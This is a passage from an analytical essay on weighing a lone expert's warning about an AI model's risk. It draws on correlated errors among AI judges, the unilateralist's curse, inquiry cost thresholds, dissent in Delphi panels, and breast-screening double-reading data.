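Suppose a second reviewer does flag the model. If the two judge independently, the second flag multiplies the odds by six again, and the probability rises from 5.7% to 27%. But they may have trained together, read the same papers or used the same faulty test. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for how often two judges err together:

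$$P(\text{both err}) = p_1 p_2 + \rho \sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two reviewers' error rates and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors. Two independent reviewers with 10% false-alarm rates would both flag a safe model 1% of the time. With a correlation of 0.4, both would flag it 4.6% of the time. If their judgements of dangerous models are equally correlated, two flags raise the probability that a model is dangerous to only 9%. The first flag alone raises it to 5.7%, so the second adds about three percentage points. A flag from an independent second reviewer would add 21.

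Another way to express the loss is to count how many independent judges a panel is worth. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources carries the same information as a smaller number of independent ones. One common estimate of that smaller number is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,\bar{\phi}}$$

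where $\bar{\phi}$ is the average correlation between pairs of judges' errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied it to nine AI models from seven families, which judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, adding more judges could never bring the total above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. The corresponding counts for human annotators on Kohli's three datasets ranged from 4.0 to 5.8, so human judges are less alike than these models, but they are far from independent too.

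This matters for AI safety because companies increasingly use AI models to check other models' work. Better models won't necessarily solve the problem, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the more accurate models had more correlated errors. Gorbett and colleagues found that using models from different developers barely helped. In one set of tests on 15 models, mixing families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but lowered the share of false claims that both models accepted only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second method of reading the models' judgements, that share rose slightly.

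A majority vote can also overrule a correct minority. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put legal questions to 15 models. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the majority answer was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. When models were wrong, they mostly chose the same wrong answer. These results don't mean a company should side with the dissenter, because the vote alone cannot show which model is right on any one question.

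People reading a panel's results are unlikely to discount agreement that isn't independent. In four experiments, *The Illusion of Consensus* found that participants were as confident in a conclusion when the agreement behind it was false as when it came from independent primary sources. A company has a harder problem if it doesn't know how its reviewers' errors are related. For that case, de Oliveira, Ishii and Lin (2023) proved in *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* that, with two actions and two possible states of the world, the strategy with the best guaranteed result uses one source and ignores the rest. This strategy guards against the worst possible correlation, which is probably too pessimistic for most panels, but the result shows how much the case for corroboration depends on independence.

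When experts share the same training, both their silence and their agreement are weaker evidence. If the four silent colleagues think so alike that they amount to one person, the lone flag implies a 2.6% chance that the risk is real, over ten times the 0.2% chance it would imply if they were independent.

### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) provides the best theoretical case against letting one person trigger action. It describes a group whose members all want what is best for everyone and can each take a particular action alone. Each member estimates the action's value with some random error. Even if the errors average zero, the person who acts will be whoever made the most favourable estimate, and a larger group is more likely to include someone whose estimate is badly wrong.

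In their model, $V$ is the true value of a harmful action and $F$ is the distribution of errors in people's estimates of it. The chance that at least one of $N$ people thinks the action is worthwhile is $1 - F(-V)^N$. If errors are normally distributed and the true value is one standard deviation below zero, one person acts wrongly 16% of the time. The chance that someone does is about 50% with four people and 82% with ten.

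Bostrom and colleagues point out that vetoes have the same problem in reverse. In Norse mythology, the goddess of the underworld promised to release the god Baldr if everything in the world wept for him, but one giantess refused, so he stayed. If ten reviewers can each stop a release that is beneficial by the same margin, at least one will stop it 82% of the time. The 41% false-alarm rate in the five-reviewer example is a mild case of this problem.

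"The Unilateralist's Curse" proposes a "principle of conformity" for groups in which any member can act alone. Each member should be less ready to do so, to the point where the group as a whole is no longer biased towards acting. Members could share their evidence, require a higher estimate of the benefit before acting, or defer to a vote or an existing institution. In the paper's simulations, a majority vote came close to the best possible result. The paper summarises deference as "comply in action, defy in thought", which leaves dissenters free to keep their opinion and argue for it.

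One objection to requiring corroboration is that it would have silenced valuable whistleblowers. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most people with the same access presumably thought he shouldn't. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that other pressures against acting alone may have been so strong that the unilateralist's curse did some good by offsetting them. An online essay, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, argues that these pressures are still strong, citing conformity, loyalty to friends and the punishment of dissenters. How strong they are is an empirical question, and the answer is likely to vary from one company to another.

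A second essay, *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, argues that the curse depends on people acting naively on their own impressions. A rational person would realise that her choice matters only if nobody else acts, and that the others' inaction suggests they disagree. Suppose 15 people must each decide whether to publish a risky paper. Publishing is equally likely to be good or harmful, and each person's impression is right 75% of the time. If everyone with a favourable impression published, a harmful paper would come out 99% of the time. In the essay's equilibrium, each person with a favourable impression publishes only about 15% of the time, and a harmful paper comes out 43% of the time. That is still much worse than a majority vote, which would be wrong less than 2% of the time.

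This reasoning can be dangerous when applied to warnings. A reviewer who sees a flaw may tell herself that if it were real, someone else would have reported it. That inference is sound if all the reviewers have examined the same evidence, but if she ran the only trial, she will withhold a warning that nobody else can give.

### Triggering an inquiry

The unilateralist's curse applies to someone who can stop the release, but a lone reviewer could instead have the power to require a check. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the theory but argues that it matters less where later safeguards exist. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug on a computer should usually pass it on even if the software predicts side effects, because many later stages of drug development can detect them. Passing a warning to an inquiry is similar, because investigators can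 find out whether it is wrong before anyone cancels the release.

An inquiry also shares information, which Bostrom and colleagues call a first line of defence against the unilateralist's curse. Investigators can examine the logs and repeat the trial to get the independent corroboration that a second vote often fails to provide. The company still needs corroboration before it takes drastic action, but the dissenter no longer has to find it herself before the company investigates.

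Suppose one flag from any of the five reviewers starts an inquiry, which confirms 90% of the real risks it examines and wrongly confirms 5% of the safe cases. When all five reviewers are equally informed, the company acts on 89% of real risks and 2% of safe cases, compared with 91% and 8% under the two-flag rule. When only one reviewer has the relevant knowledge, it acts on 66% of real risks, compared with 23% under the two-flag rule.

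Letting a single warning trigger an inquiry means investigating 41% of all safe models. At $100,000 per inquiry, that would cost over $400 million for every 10,000 safe models. Bostrom and colleagues say that the curse persists in a milder form even for actions that people can undo, because undoing mistakes wastes resources. Armstrong also thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and puts future AI in all three categories. In these cases, reviewers can't count on a later stage to catch what they let through, which supports caution about releasing a model as much as caution about raising an alarm. Separating inquiry from action therefore answers most of the case against lone triggers, but a company still has to decide which warnings merit an inquiry.

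### When an inquiry is worth its cost

An inquiry is worth opening if

$$p \times L \times s > C$$

where $p$ is the probability that the warning is right, $L$ is the loss the company could still avoid, $s$ is the chance that the inquiry finds the problem and prevents the loss, and $C$ is the inquiry's cost, including any delay. Suppose the avoidable loss is $50 million, the inquiry has a 50% chance of success and it costs $100,000. The break-even probability is then 0.4%.

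| Who else could have seen the danger? | Probability after one flag | Expected saving | Open an inquiry? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 5.7% | $1.4 million | Yes |
| Four colleagues who think as one | 2.6% | $660,000 | Yes |
| Four independent, equally informed colleagues | 0.2% | $59,000 | No |

The tenth expert's warning passes easily. Even if the company decided that her 60% was a hundred times too high, the resulting 0.6% would still justify checking the trial, though not cancelling the release if that cost $100 million.

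The inquiry's chance of success is the easiest term to forget. It is higher when the warning identifies a particular log file or a trial that someone can repeat than when the expert describes only a general unease. It also falls with time, because an inquiry that finishes after the release may find the flaw too late to prevent the harm.

A serious objection is that the formula can justify almost anything if the loss is large enough. Suppose someone with no evidence announces that the model will destroy civilisation. The company values that loss at $1,000 trillion and can't honestly put the probability below one in a billion. If the inquiry has a 50% chance of success, the expected saving is $500,000, five times the cost of the inquiry. If the company raised its threshold, the person could name a larger loss. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging.

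Part of the answer is that the 50% was too generous, because an inquiry has almost no chance of finding anything if there is no trial to repeat and no mechanism to test. Someone could also claim, just as baselessly, that delaying this model will destroy civilisation because a reckless competitor will fill the gap. Without evidence, the company has no reason to take one story more seriously than the other.

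The company could also refuse to investigate any warning below a minimum probability, say one in 10,000. This rule is simple and prevents the worst abuses, but the threshold is arbitrary and can exclude real dangers. A hundred releases that each have a one-in-20,000 chance of causing catastrophe would all fall below it, yet their combined risk is about 0.5%. If the company sets a minimum, it should therefore apply it to the combined risk of the whole series. Decision theorists don't agree on how to weigh very small probabilities of catastrophe, but a warning with a 0.2% or 5.7% chance of being right is far too probable to raise that problem.

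## What happens to minority answers in Delphi panels

A lone warning may disappear before a Delphi panel reports, in which case the company can't investigate it. If one expert in ten gives an estimate of 60% and the rest give lower ones, she may reduce hers to match, or she may stop answering the questionnaires. Even if she does neither, the organisers may declare the question settled over her objection. Good experiments have tested why panellists change their answers, but there is very little data on which panellists leave.

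### Lone dissenters in face-to-face groups

While Dalkey and Helmer were looking for an alternative to committee meetings, the psychologist Solomon Asch was measuring how a group affects a lone dissenter. In his experiments of the early 1950s, people in a group took turns saying which of three lines matched another in length. All but one of the people worked for Asch, and on some trials they all gave the same obviously wrong answer. The real participants went along with them on about a third of those trials. When Asch planted one ally who answered correctly, so that the participant was no longer the only dissenter, participants followed the majority only about a quarter as often.

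Asch's participants could see the right answer for themselves, but on an expert panel only one person may know the decisive fact. In 1985 Garold Stasser and William Titus asked small groups to choose the best of several candidates for student president. They gave some facts about the candidates to every member and others to only one, so that the best candidate looked best only if the group pooled what it knew. Most groups spent their time discussing facts they already shared and chose someone else. Psychologists call this a hidden profile. In 2012 Li Lu and colleagues combined 65 studies of hidden profiles and found that these groups were eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had every fact.

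Even a member who speaks up with the right answer may not persuade the rest. Patrick Laughlin and Alan Ellis explained in 1986 that a group usually adopts one member's correct answer to a problem in mathematics or logic, because he can show the others why it is right. On questions of general knowledge he has no such proof, and he usually needs at least one supporter. The tenth expert is in both positions, because she can use the logs to prove what happened in her trial but not to prove that her 60% estimate is right.

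Some organisations that lack dissent appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the majority, whatever that person believes. In 2001 Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared devil's advocates with people who sincerely held a minority view. Groups came up with more original solutions when the dissent was sincere, so a devil's advocate is a poor substitute for keeping a real dissenter on the panel.

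### Experiments with anonymous panels

Delphi panellists don't know who disagrees, but they do learn what the majority thinks. Bolger and Wright (2011), in *Improving the Delphi process*, reviewed the psychology of groups and concluded that anonymity removes only some of the pressure to agree. Panellists may still want to fit in, and may take agreement as a sign of truth. When a minority is right, this pressure can make the panel's final answer less accurate.

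In *Does the Delphi process lead to increased accuracy in group-based judgmental forecasts*, Bolger, Stranieri and colleagues (2011) looked for this effect among people forecasting Australian rules football. The majority's opinion, right or wrong, was the strongest influence on whether panellists changed their forecasts. Adding written reasons to the feedback did not prevent this. Panellists who were less confident in their forecasts were also more likely to change them.

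Following the majority is often sensible, because on many questions most people are roughly right, but it fails when most people make the same mistake. *Judgment change during Delphi-like procedures* (Rowe, Wright and McColl, 2005) studied how majorities, expertise and confidence affect changes of mind. It found that feedback improved accuracy whether it consisted of statistics or arguments, according to *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy* (Gürçay, Mellers and Baron, 2014).

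In *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly*, Girard, Pavlov and Wilson (2016) gave 52 students five tricky questions, each with one right answer, one wrong answer and the option "I am not sure". The students answered each question ten times. Between attempts they saw how many of the people linked to them had chosen each option, but they could not exchange reasons. A right answer earned ten tokens, "I am not sure" earned six and a wrong answer earned nothing, so students who didn't know the answer would earn more on average by saying so than by guessing.

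| Question | Right at first | Wrong at first | Unsure at first | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If 5 machines make 5 widgets in 5 minutes, how long do 100 machines take to make 100? | 41% | 35% | 24% | 60% |
| Which cards must you turn over to test a rule about their two sides? | 25% | 46% | 29% | 27% |
| What is the name of a character in a film series? | 37% | 8% | 55% | 78% |
| Is the Great Wall of China the only man-made object visible from the Moon? | 41% | 27% | 32% | 59% |
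| Does a picture contain more black or white dots? | 25% | 16% | 59% | 82% |

On the card question and the dots question, a quarter of the students each time started with the right answer. After ten attempts, that share had barely moved for the cards but had risen to 82% for the dots. On the dots, most of the other students had said they were unsure and were free to follow whoever seemed to know. On the cards, nearly half had confidently chosen a tempting wrong answer.

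The experiment also differed in that the researchers gave one member of the group the correct answer, since nobody could tell the number of dots by looking, and told everyone that one member had it. The unsure students therefore had good reason to wait for a definite answer and copy it. This suggests that one informed person can persuade an anonymous panel if the others know that somebody has inside information. The company's organisers could achieve something similar by telling all ten experts that one of them had tested the safeguard.

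Across all five questions, students who were right at first stayed right in later attempts about 90% of the time. Those who began unsure ended up right about half the time, and those who began wrong about a quarter of the time. If the 90% figure also held for the card question, the correct minority there kept its answer but failed to persuade the others. A panel that took the most common answer to that question would have been wrong.

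The experiment by Girard and colleagues was small and had no comparison group that answered without feedback. The students also had only 30 seconds for each revision, which is hardly enough to rethink a logic problem. Rahwan and colleagues had earlier used the same widget question and got a different result. Wrong answers were several times more common than right ones at the start, yet the right answer quickly prevailed in three of the four networks that let people see each other's answers. Those participants wrote in an exact number, whereas Girard's students chose between "at least 50 minutes" and "less than 50 minutes". Girard and colleagues suggest that an exact answer is easier to check once someone has proposed it. This fits Laughlin's finding and gives a dissenter reason to state her evidence in a form that others can verify.

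### How readily people give way

Panellists looked much more stubborn in a larger, more recent experiment. In *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023) asked 252 people ten yes-or-no questions about coming events, such as whether Vladimir Putin would send troops into another country's territory. After answering, each person saw between six and 18 answers from an earlier group, with reasons. Two thirds of these answers always contradicted the participant's own. Participants could then change their minds.

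Panelists rarely changed their answers. Even in the conditions with the most changes, they changed just over one answer in ten. About as many changes made the answer worse as made it better, so the panels became no more accurate. Panelists who scored high on a test of open-mindedness changed their answers more often, but those who began with little confidence did not.

Changes from wrong to right answers were as common as changes from right to wrong, but people who were right may still have been slightly less likely to change their minds. Most participants began with the correct answer on eight of the ten questions, and they split evenly on the other two. If a third of all first answers were wrong, equal numbers of changes in each direction would mean that people who were wrong changed their minds twice as often as people who were right.

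This is compatible with the football study, where the majority was the strongest influence on change, because the strongest of several influences can still be weak. The 2023 experiment could not measure the effect of a majority's size, because everyone faced the same majority of two to one. Its participants also had to answer yes or no, so they could only keep their answer or reverse it, whereas a panellist who gives a probability can make a partial concession, such as moving from 60% to 40%.

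The quality of the reasons probably does not explain the difference. Bolger and colleagues thought the reasons they supplied in 2023 were more persuasive than those panellists had written in the football study, which should have led to more changes of mind, not fewer. They noted that people often give too much weight to their own opinion and may read new arguments in a way that favours it. They also noted that answers in real Delphi panels usually change substantially between rounds, and suspected that something about the 2023 study's questions or participants had made people less likely to change theirs.

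The 2023 experiment never tested a lone dissenter, which is its most important limitation for judging lone warnings. Even in the smallest groups, two of the six other answers agreed with the participant. If one ally makes as much difference in an anonymous panel as in Asch's experiments, people outnumbered two to one may keep their answers where someone outnumbered nine to one would not. The experiment's reassuring results about sizeable minorities may therefore not apply to one expert who disagrees with nine others.

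### The case for Delphi

Even so, the evidence favours Delphi over skipping the discussion and averaging the first answers. Rowe and Wright reviewed studies that compared Delphi with a plain average of independent estimates. Delphi did better in 12, worse in two and about the same in two more. Against ordinary meetings, it did better in five studies and worse in one. The 12 favourable results are weaker evidence than the count suggests, because only five were statistically significant and two of those five may have used the same data. Many of the studies also tested students on almanac questions. Still, 12 to two is a respectable record, and no comparable evidence favours leaving experts in isolation.

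In 1987, Frederick Parenté and Janet Anderson-Parenté proposed that the gains occur because better-informed panellists, or "hold outs", keep their answers while less-informed "swingers" move towards the group average. The average then shifts towards the hold outs, and so towards the truth. Rowe and Wright found support for this in a 1996 experiment. Panellists whose first answers were more accurate changed them less in later rounds, and the group's accuracy improved.

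The same experiment compared three kinds of second round. Some panellists answered again without feedback, some first saw the group's averages, and some saw the others' reasons but no averages. Those who saw reasons changed their answers least, but their changes tended to be towards the truth, and their accuracy improved the most. The other panellists moved further without getting closer to the right answer. This is encouraging for a dissenter with good evidence. It conflicts with the football study, where reasons did not stop people from following the majority, although that study added reasons to the other feedback instead of replacing it.

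However, good judges sometimes give in to the group. Collins's *Improving deliberation* describes a 1989 experiment by the psychologist Janet Sniezek in which some groups chose one member to decide for them, and chose fairly well. But after the group discussion, the chosen members who changed their estimates all moved towards the group's average, and their final estimates had 8.5% more error than their first ones. The groups were small and made up of undergraduates, so the experiment shows that this can happen but doesn't establish how often.

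The theory of holdouts also depends on how the first answers are spread. Suppose the true value is 50, two informed panellists answer 50 and the others are scattered between 20 and 80. The average is already close to the truth, and panellists who move towards it will improve. On the company's panel, nine of the ten answers are 1%. If the tenth expert is right and holds out, the organisers still send round a median of 1%, which gives the other nine no reason to move.

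Gürçay, Mellers and Baron offer a simple model that makes this easier to see. They asked students to estimate 16 quantities, such as the height of the world's tallest building. Students who worked alone did no better at their second attempt on any question. Those who first discussed the question online for 90 seconds, in groups of eight to ten, improved on 12 of the 16. To describe how people revise, Gürçay and colleagues propose that

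$$\text{second estimate} = \frac{c}{n} \times \text{first estimate} + \frac{n-c}{n} \times \text{group median}$$

where $n$ is the size of the group and $c$ is the number of other members whom the person expects to be less accurate than she is. If the tenth expert thinks that five of her nine colleagues know less about the question than she does, her second answer will be halfway between 60% and 1%, or 30.5%. The other nine stay at 1% whatever they think of themselves, because they are already at the median.

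The panel's mean then falls from 6.9% to just under 4%, below the company's 5% limit, and the release goes ahead even though nobody has learned anything new about the model. To keep the mean above 5%, the tenth expert would have to believe that at least seven of her nine colleagues were less accurate than she was. Real panellists may not follow this formula, and her reasons might persuade some of the nine.

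### Changes of mind in real panels

Experts on working panels seem to change their answers more readily than the participants in the 2023 experiment, and they do not all move in the same direction. In *Nature and Predictors of Response Changes in Modified-Delphi Panels*, Khodyakov and Chen examined two online panels in which 55 people rated the same 38 questions before and after a discussion. Of 1,846 pairs of ratings, 28% moved towards the group's median and 19% moved away from it. Two in five changes were away from the median, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that Delphi simply pushes people towards agreement.

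But these totals combine panellists whose first ratings differed widely. Someone at the median can only move away from it, and someone at the end of the scale can only move back, so the share of all ratings that moved towards the median is a poor guide to what happened to the outliers. Some of the outliers' movement would also happen without any pressure, because a person who gives an unusually high rating by mistake or on a whim will probably give a lower one next time.

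Panellists' explanations suggest that both reflection and other people's influence lead them to change their scores. Fish, MacLennan and colleagues (2020), in *'Vicarious thinking' was a key driver of score change in Delphi surveys*, collected 2,298 reasons for changed scores from three panels that were deciding what cancer trials should measure. The most common reason, given 482 times, was having had time to reflect. Another 424 reasons involved considering someone else's point of view, and 291 of those came from seeing other people's scores. More items met the panels' definition of consensus in the second round than in the first. Influence could be more common than these counts suggest, because people may prefer to say that they reflected than that they followed others.

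Makkonen, Hujala and Uusivuori (2016), in *Policy experts' propensity to change their opinion along Delphi rounds*, found a clearer majority influence in a panel on farming and forestry policy, where the majority's position encouraged others to change their opinions. Panellists who responded in extreme terms to the arguments they were shown tended to keep their opinions. On the farming measures, interest group representatives were more persistent than officials, researchers and members of non-governmental organisations. Age, gender and education made no clear difference.

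The interest groups make it harder to treat persistence as a sign of knowledge. A farmers' representative may hold out because he knows more about farming, or because his members would lose money. The same problem arises on an AI panel with members who work for the developer or for a campaign against it.

### Whether dissenters drop out more often

A dissenter who doesn't want to give in or keep defending herself can leave the panel. This would make the panel look more united even though nobody had changed their mind. Suppose 15 of 20 panellists (75%) support a statement. If two of the five opponents don't return the next questionnaire, agreement rises to 15 of 18 (83%), and the statement passes an 80% threshold.

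Belton, Wright and colleagues, in *Delphi with feedback of rationales*, state as fact that people with dissenting views are more likely to drop out when many panellists leave, and cite a 2019 article by Susan Humphrey-Murto and Maarten de Wit. Sinha, Smyth and Williamson (2011) were less definite in *Using the Delphi Technique to Determine Which Outcomes to Measure*. They wrote that people with minority opinions "may be more likely" to leave, and gave no figures. A recent review of health panels, *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus*, quotes a similar suspicion from Gargon and colleagues and says the reasons for dropping out are under-researched.

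The earliest evidence seems to be a 1984 paper by Michael Bardecki on how participants respond to Delphi. He reported that panellists with more extreme views were more likely to leave, but according to a 1999 review by Rowe and Wright, he did not fully describe the study behind this. In 2001, Rowe and Wright cited Bardecki only for the general point that panellists drop out. They thought those who left might be the worst panellists or merely the busiest and most impatient, and said the question still needed an answer. Even so, later writers have stated Bardecki's claim more firmly as they repeated it.

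A few studies have checked directly whether panelists who drop out gave different ratings from those who stay. *Defining Quality Standards for Intensive Home Based Treatment Programs* describes a panel on mental health care for young people in which only 38 of 74 participants completed the second round. The researchers found no significant difference between the first-round ratings of those who stayed and those who left, but they used a very strict significance level of 0.001. With groups of 38 and 36, the average ratings would have had to differ by about 0.8 standard deviations, a large gap, to reach significance. The panel could have lost many of its dissenters without the test showing it.

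Comparing averages is also the wrong test for this purpose, because if the strongest supporters and the strongest opponents both leave, their average rating can match that of the people who stayed. *STrengthening the Reporting Of Pharmacogenetic Studies* has this weakness, since it plotted each person's average first-round score against whether that person returned. Other studies compare panelists' backgrounds instead of their opinions, although two people with the same job can disagree completely. When a panel of radiologists fell from 21 to 14 members, *Delphi consensus of specialist radiologists on imaging criteria for gadolinium contrast use* compared the jobs and experience of those who left and those who stayed, and concluded that the losses had probably not changed the panel much.

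Asking people why they left is not much more informative. In *Beyond the canvas*, a study of artistic giftedness, nine of 120 panellists missed the second round. Five cited a lack of time, three gave personal reasons and one had lost interest. These answers may be true, but panellists who were tired of being asked to justify their views might also say they had no time, to be polite.

The most suggestive evidence comes from an experiment on a working panel. Meijering and Tobi (2016), in *The effect of controlled opinion feedback on Delphi features*, gave some experts the panel's reasons and summary statistics, and others only the reasons. More experts dropped out of the group that saw the statistics. The statistics may have discouraged outliers from continuing by showing them how isolated they were, but the experiment does not establish this, because the additional dropouts may not have been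 outliers.

On this evidence, dissenters plausibly leave more often, but nobody has shown this convincingly. Organisers could easily test it by using the first-round answers they already have to check whether the people who left had been further from the median. They can also reduce the damage by continuing to invite people who miss a round. *Development of a checklist of standard items for processing individual participant data* describes a plan to do this specifically to lower the chance of a false consensus. On a panel of ten, if the tenth expert leaves, every remaining answer is 1%, and the final report may not mention that she took part. The simplest precaution on a panel that small is to phone anyone who stops replying.

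### What a consensus threshold hides

Even if a dissenter stays to the end, the result may not show their objection. With a threshold of 75%, the organisers of a 20-person panel will record a consensus even if five members object, and with 80%, even if four do. The report may then list the statement as agreed, in the same form as one that all 20 supported.

Thresholds also do not show why people object. Sinha and colleagues point out that an apparent consensus can conceal major disagreement because a cut-off score does not show how strongly the minority feels. They reviewed 15 Delphi studies on what clinical trials should measure. Only seven reported how the final answers were distributed, so readers of the other eight could not have told a mild reservation from a serious objection. None of the 15 reported the results for every item in every round.

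Some organisers limit the size of the opposition as well as requiring a majority. In *A protocol for the development of core outcome sets for effectiveness trials*, which concerns kidney cancer, panellists score each item from one to nine. An item passes only if at least 70% of each group of panellists score it seven or more and no more than 15% score it three or less. This is better than a simple majority because it blocks an item that a sizeable minority rejects. But the rule would still let the company's panel of ten record a consensus against a lone dissenter, who makes up only 10% of the panel. Protecting that dissenter would require a limit below 10%, which would in effect give every panellist a veto.

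Thresholds can do more harm when a panel is drawing up a list. In *Practice Areas, Skills, and Core Competencies of Advanced Practice Physiotherapists*, the organisers planned to keep items that at least 70% of panellists rated as relevant, drop those with 30% or less, and ask again about the rest. That may be reasonable for physiotherapists' skills, but a company that used the same rule to decide which dangers to test for would drop a danger that three of its ten experts considered relevant. It would also drop a danger that only one expert had noticed, even though that might be the one it most needed to hear about.

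In *Delphi Assessment*, a report published by RAND, which developed the method, Sackman (1974) argued that Delphi produces agreement by group suggestion rather than real consensus. *(Con)Figuring out influence*, a Delphi study of decisions in emergency departments, acknowledges that the method conceals dissenting opinions and that its panellists may have changed their answers because they assumed the majority must be right.

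A threshold is defensible when agreement is the aim. Doctors who want their trials to measure the same things need a common list, and a slightly imperfect list that everyone uses may be better than several good ones. But the chance that an AI model will cause a catastrophe does not depend on how many experts agree about it.

### Panels designed to bring out disagreement

The best-known alternative is the policy Delphi, which Murray Turoff introduced in 1970. Its organisers recruit people with opposing views and use the rounds to collect the strongest arguments for and against each option, rather than to produce a single answer. Panellists typically rate how desirable and feasible each option is, how important each argument is and how confident they are in it. The decision-makers receive a description of the competing positions and make the choice themselves.

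If the company ran its panel this way, all ten experts would have to defend their estimates, including the nine who said 1%. The organisers would ask the tenth expert for the best case that the safeguard's flaw will spread, and the nine for the best case that it will not. They would then ask both sides what test could settle the matter.

The majority can still influence experts when a panel does not aim for consensus, however. Makkonen and colleagues found that the majority's position led people to change their minds in the farming and forestry panel, which was a policy Delphi. Organisers who want to weaken that influence also have to consider what feedback they give. In Meijering and Tobi's experiment, agreement fell on some of the items when experts saw only each other's reasons, and experts who also saw statistics were more likely to drop out. Leaving out the statistics may therefore help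 a panel keep its disagreements and its members. However, the experts said they preferred to receive both reasons and statistics, and without any numbers the other nine might not realise how much the panel disagrees.

Another variant gives up anonymity to get a better discussion. *A novel approach to reducing uncertainty* (1991) describes a "group Delphi" on the risks of spreading sewage sludge on farmland. Experts met for one day and answered the same questionnaire several times in small groups whose membership changed. They also held discussions as a whole panel. The aim was to build agreement where possible and define the remaining disagreement. Rotating the groups gives a dissenter several chances to find an ally, but she has to make her case in person, under the kind of pressure Delphi's inventors were trying to avoid.

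Circulating everyone's reasons takes time, and organisers sometimes worry that panellists will stop reading. Belton and colleagues asked the 252 participants in the 2023 experiment how demanding they had found it. Even those who read 18 other answers with reasons rated the workload as moderate, and larger groups showed no sign of being less engaged. A panel of ten can therefore circulate a full statement from every member, including the one who disagrees, without overburdening panellists.

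The studies in Rowe and Wright's count compared ordinary Delphi panels with averages and meetings, so they cannot show whether panels designed for disagreement judge risks more accurately. The better argument for panels designed for disagreement is that they give the company something to investigate. Even an ordinary Delphi panel can end when the answers stop changing rather than when the panellists agree. The organisers can then tell the company that nobody has yet repeated the trial.

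## Records of single alarms in medicine, drug safety and public warnings

The earlier example used made-up error rates for its five reviewers. Breast screening can supply real ones, because many programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) and then track which women develop cancer. Drug safety and public health also have long records of early warnings, but with much less thorough follow-up.

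### Two radiologists and one flag

Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues (2022), in *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, analysed records of 487,118 women screened by BreastScreen Norway, the national programme for women aged 50 to 69. Two radiologists independently score each breast from 1 (normal) to 5 (high suspicion of cancer). If either gives a score of 2 or more, they discuss the images at a consensus meeting and bring in a third radiologist if they can't agree. They then either recall the woman for tests or dismiss the concern, so one radiologist can force a discussion but not a recall.

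| | Only one radiologist flagged | Both flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Women flagged | 35,818 | 14,204 |
| Dismissed at the meeting | 27,008 | 3,234 |
| Recalled for tests | 8,810 | 10,970 |
| Cancers found after recall | 697 | 2,327 |
| Cancers that appeared after dismissal, before the next screening | 97 | 20 |
| Cancers found at the next screening after dismissal | 243 | 34 |

If Norway had recalled only women whom both radiologists flagged, it would have made 45% fewer recalls and cut false alarms from 16,756 to 8,643. It would also have missed 697 of the 3,024 cancers, or 23%. Recalls after a lone flag found cancer 8% of the time, compared with 21% when both radiologists had flagged the woman. Acting on lone flags therefore produced about 12 false alarms for each extra cancer found. Most people would probably accept that ratio, because the disease can kill and a false alarm usually means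 a few more tests.

The 23% may overstate the harm, because the cancers that only one radiologist spotted were less advanced. Their median diameter was 11 mm, compared with 14 mm for the others, and fewer had spread to the lymph nodes. A quarter were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that has not invaded the surrounding tissue. Some of these women would have done just as well if the next screening, two years later, had found the cancer.

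The consensus meeting is the main check on false alarms, and it dismissed three quarters of the lone flags. If the programme had also recalled the women whose flags were dismissed, it would have made 27,008 more recalls to look for the 340 cancers that turned up later. That is about 79 recalls per cancer, even if all 340 had already been visible.

The meeting also dismissed some women wrongly. Of the women it dismissed, 117 developed an interval cancer, meaning one that appears between screenings, and 97 of them had been flagged by only one radiologist. Women whom neither radiologist had flagged developed interval cancers at a rate of 1.7 per 1,000, so about 45 cancers would be expected anyway among the 27,008 women dismissed after a lone flag. The rest suggest that a lone flag still indicated a higher risk of cancer after two or three radiologists had discussed and rejected it. Martiniussen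 and colleagues take this as a reason for more personalised follow-up.

Of the 911 interval cancers, 735 occurred in women whom neither radiologist had flagged, so no rule for handling a lone warning would have helped them.

### Screening without a meeting

*Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) followed 99,013 mammograms in a region in the south of the Netherlands where either of two radiologists could have a woman recalled without discussion. The second radiologist did not know what the first had decided. The first readers recalled 2,928 women, of whom 616 had cancer. The second readers recalled another 612 and found 82 more cancers, which increased the number of cancers detected by 13% and the number of recalls by 21%. About seven in ten of the extra women needed only further imaging and no biopsy, so many of these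 false alarms required fairly little follow-up.

Coolen and colleagues caution that radiologists may read differently when they know a colleague will look at the same images. People also seem likely to speak up more readily when the immediate consequence is small. In Norway, where a flag leads to a discussion, 10% of the women were flagged by at least one radiologist, compared with under 4% in the Dutch region, where a flag leads to a recall. However, the programmes differ in other ways, including the women's ages.

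In the Dutch programme, the mammographers who take the X-rays also note whether they would recall the woman, although their opinion does not count as a reading. When a mammographer was worried about images that both radiologists had passed, a supervising radiologist looked at them again. This led to 22 more recalls, and six of those women had cancer. That is a higher rate of cancer per recall than the radiologists achieved themselves, though the numbers are small and the supervisor had already picked out the most worrying cases.

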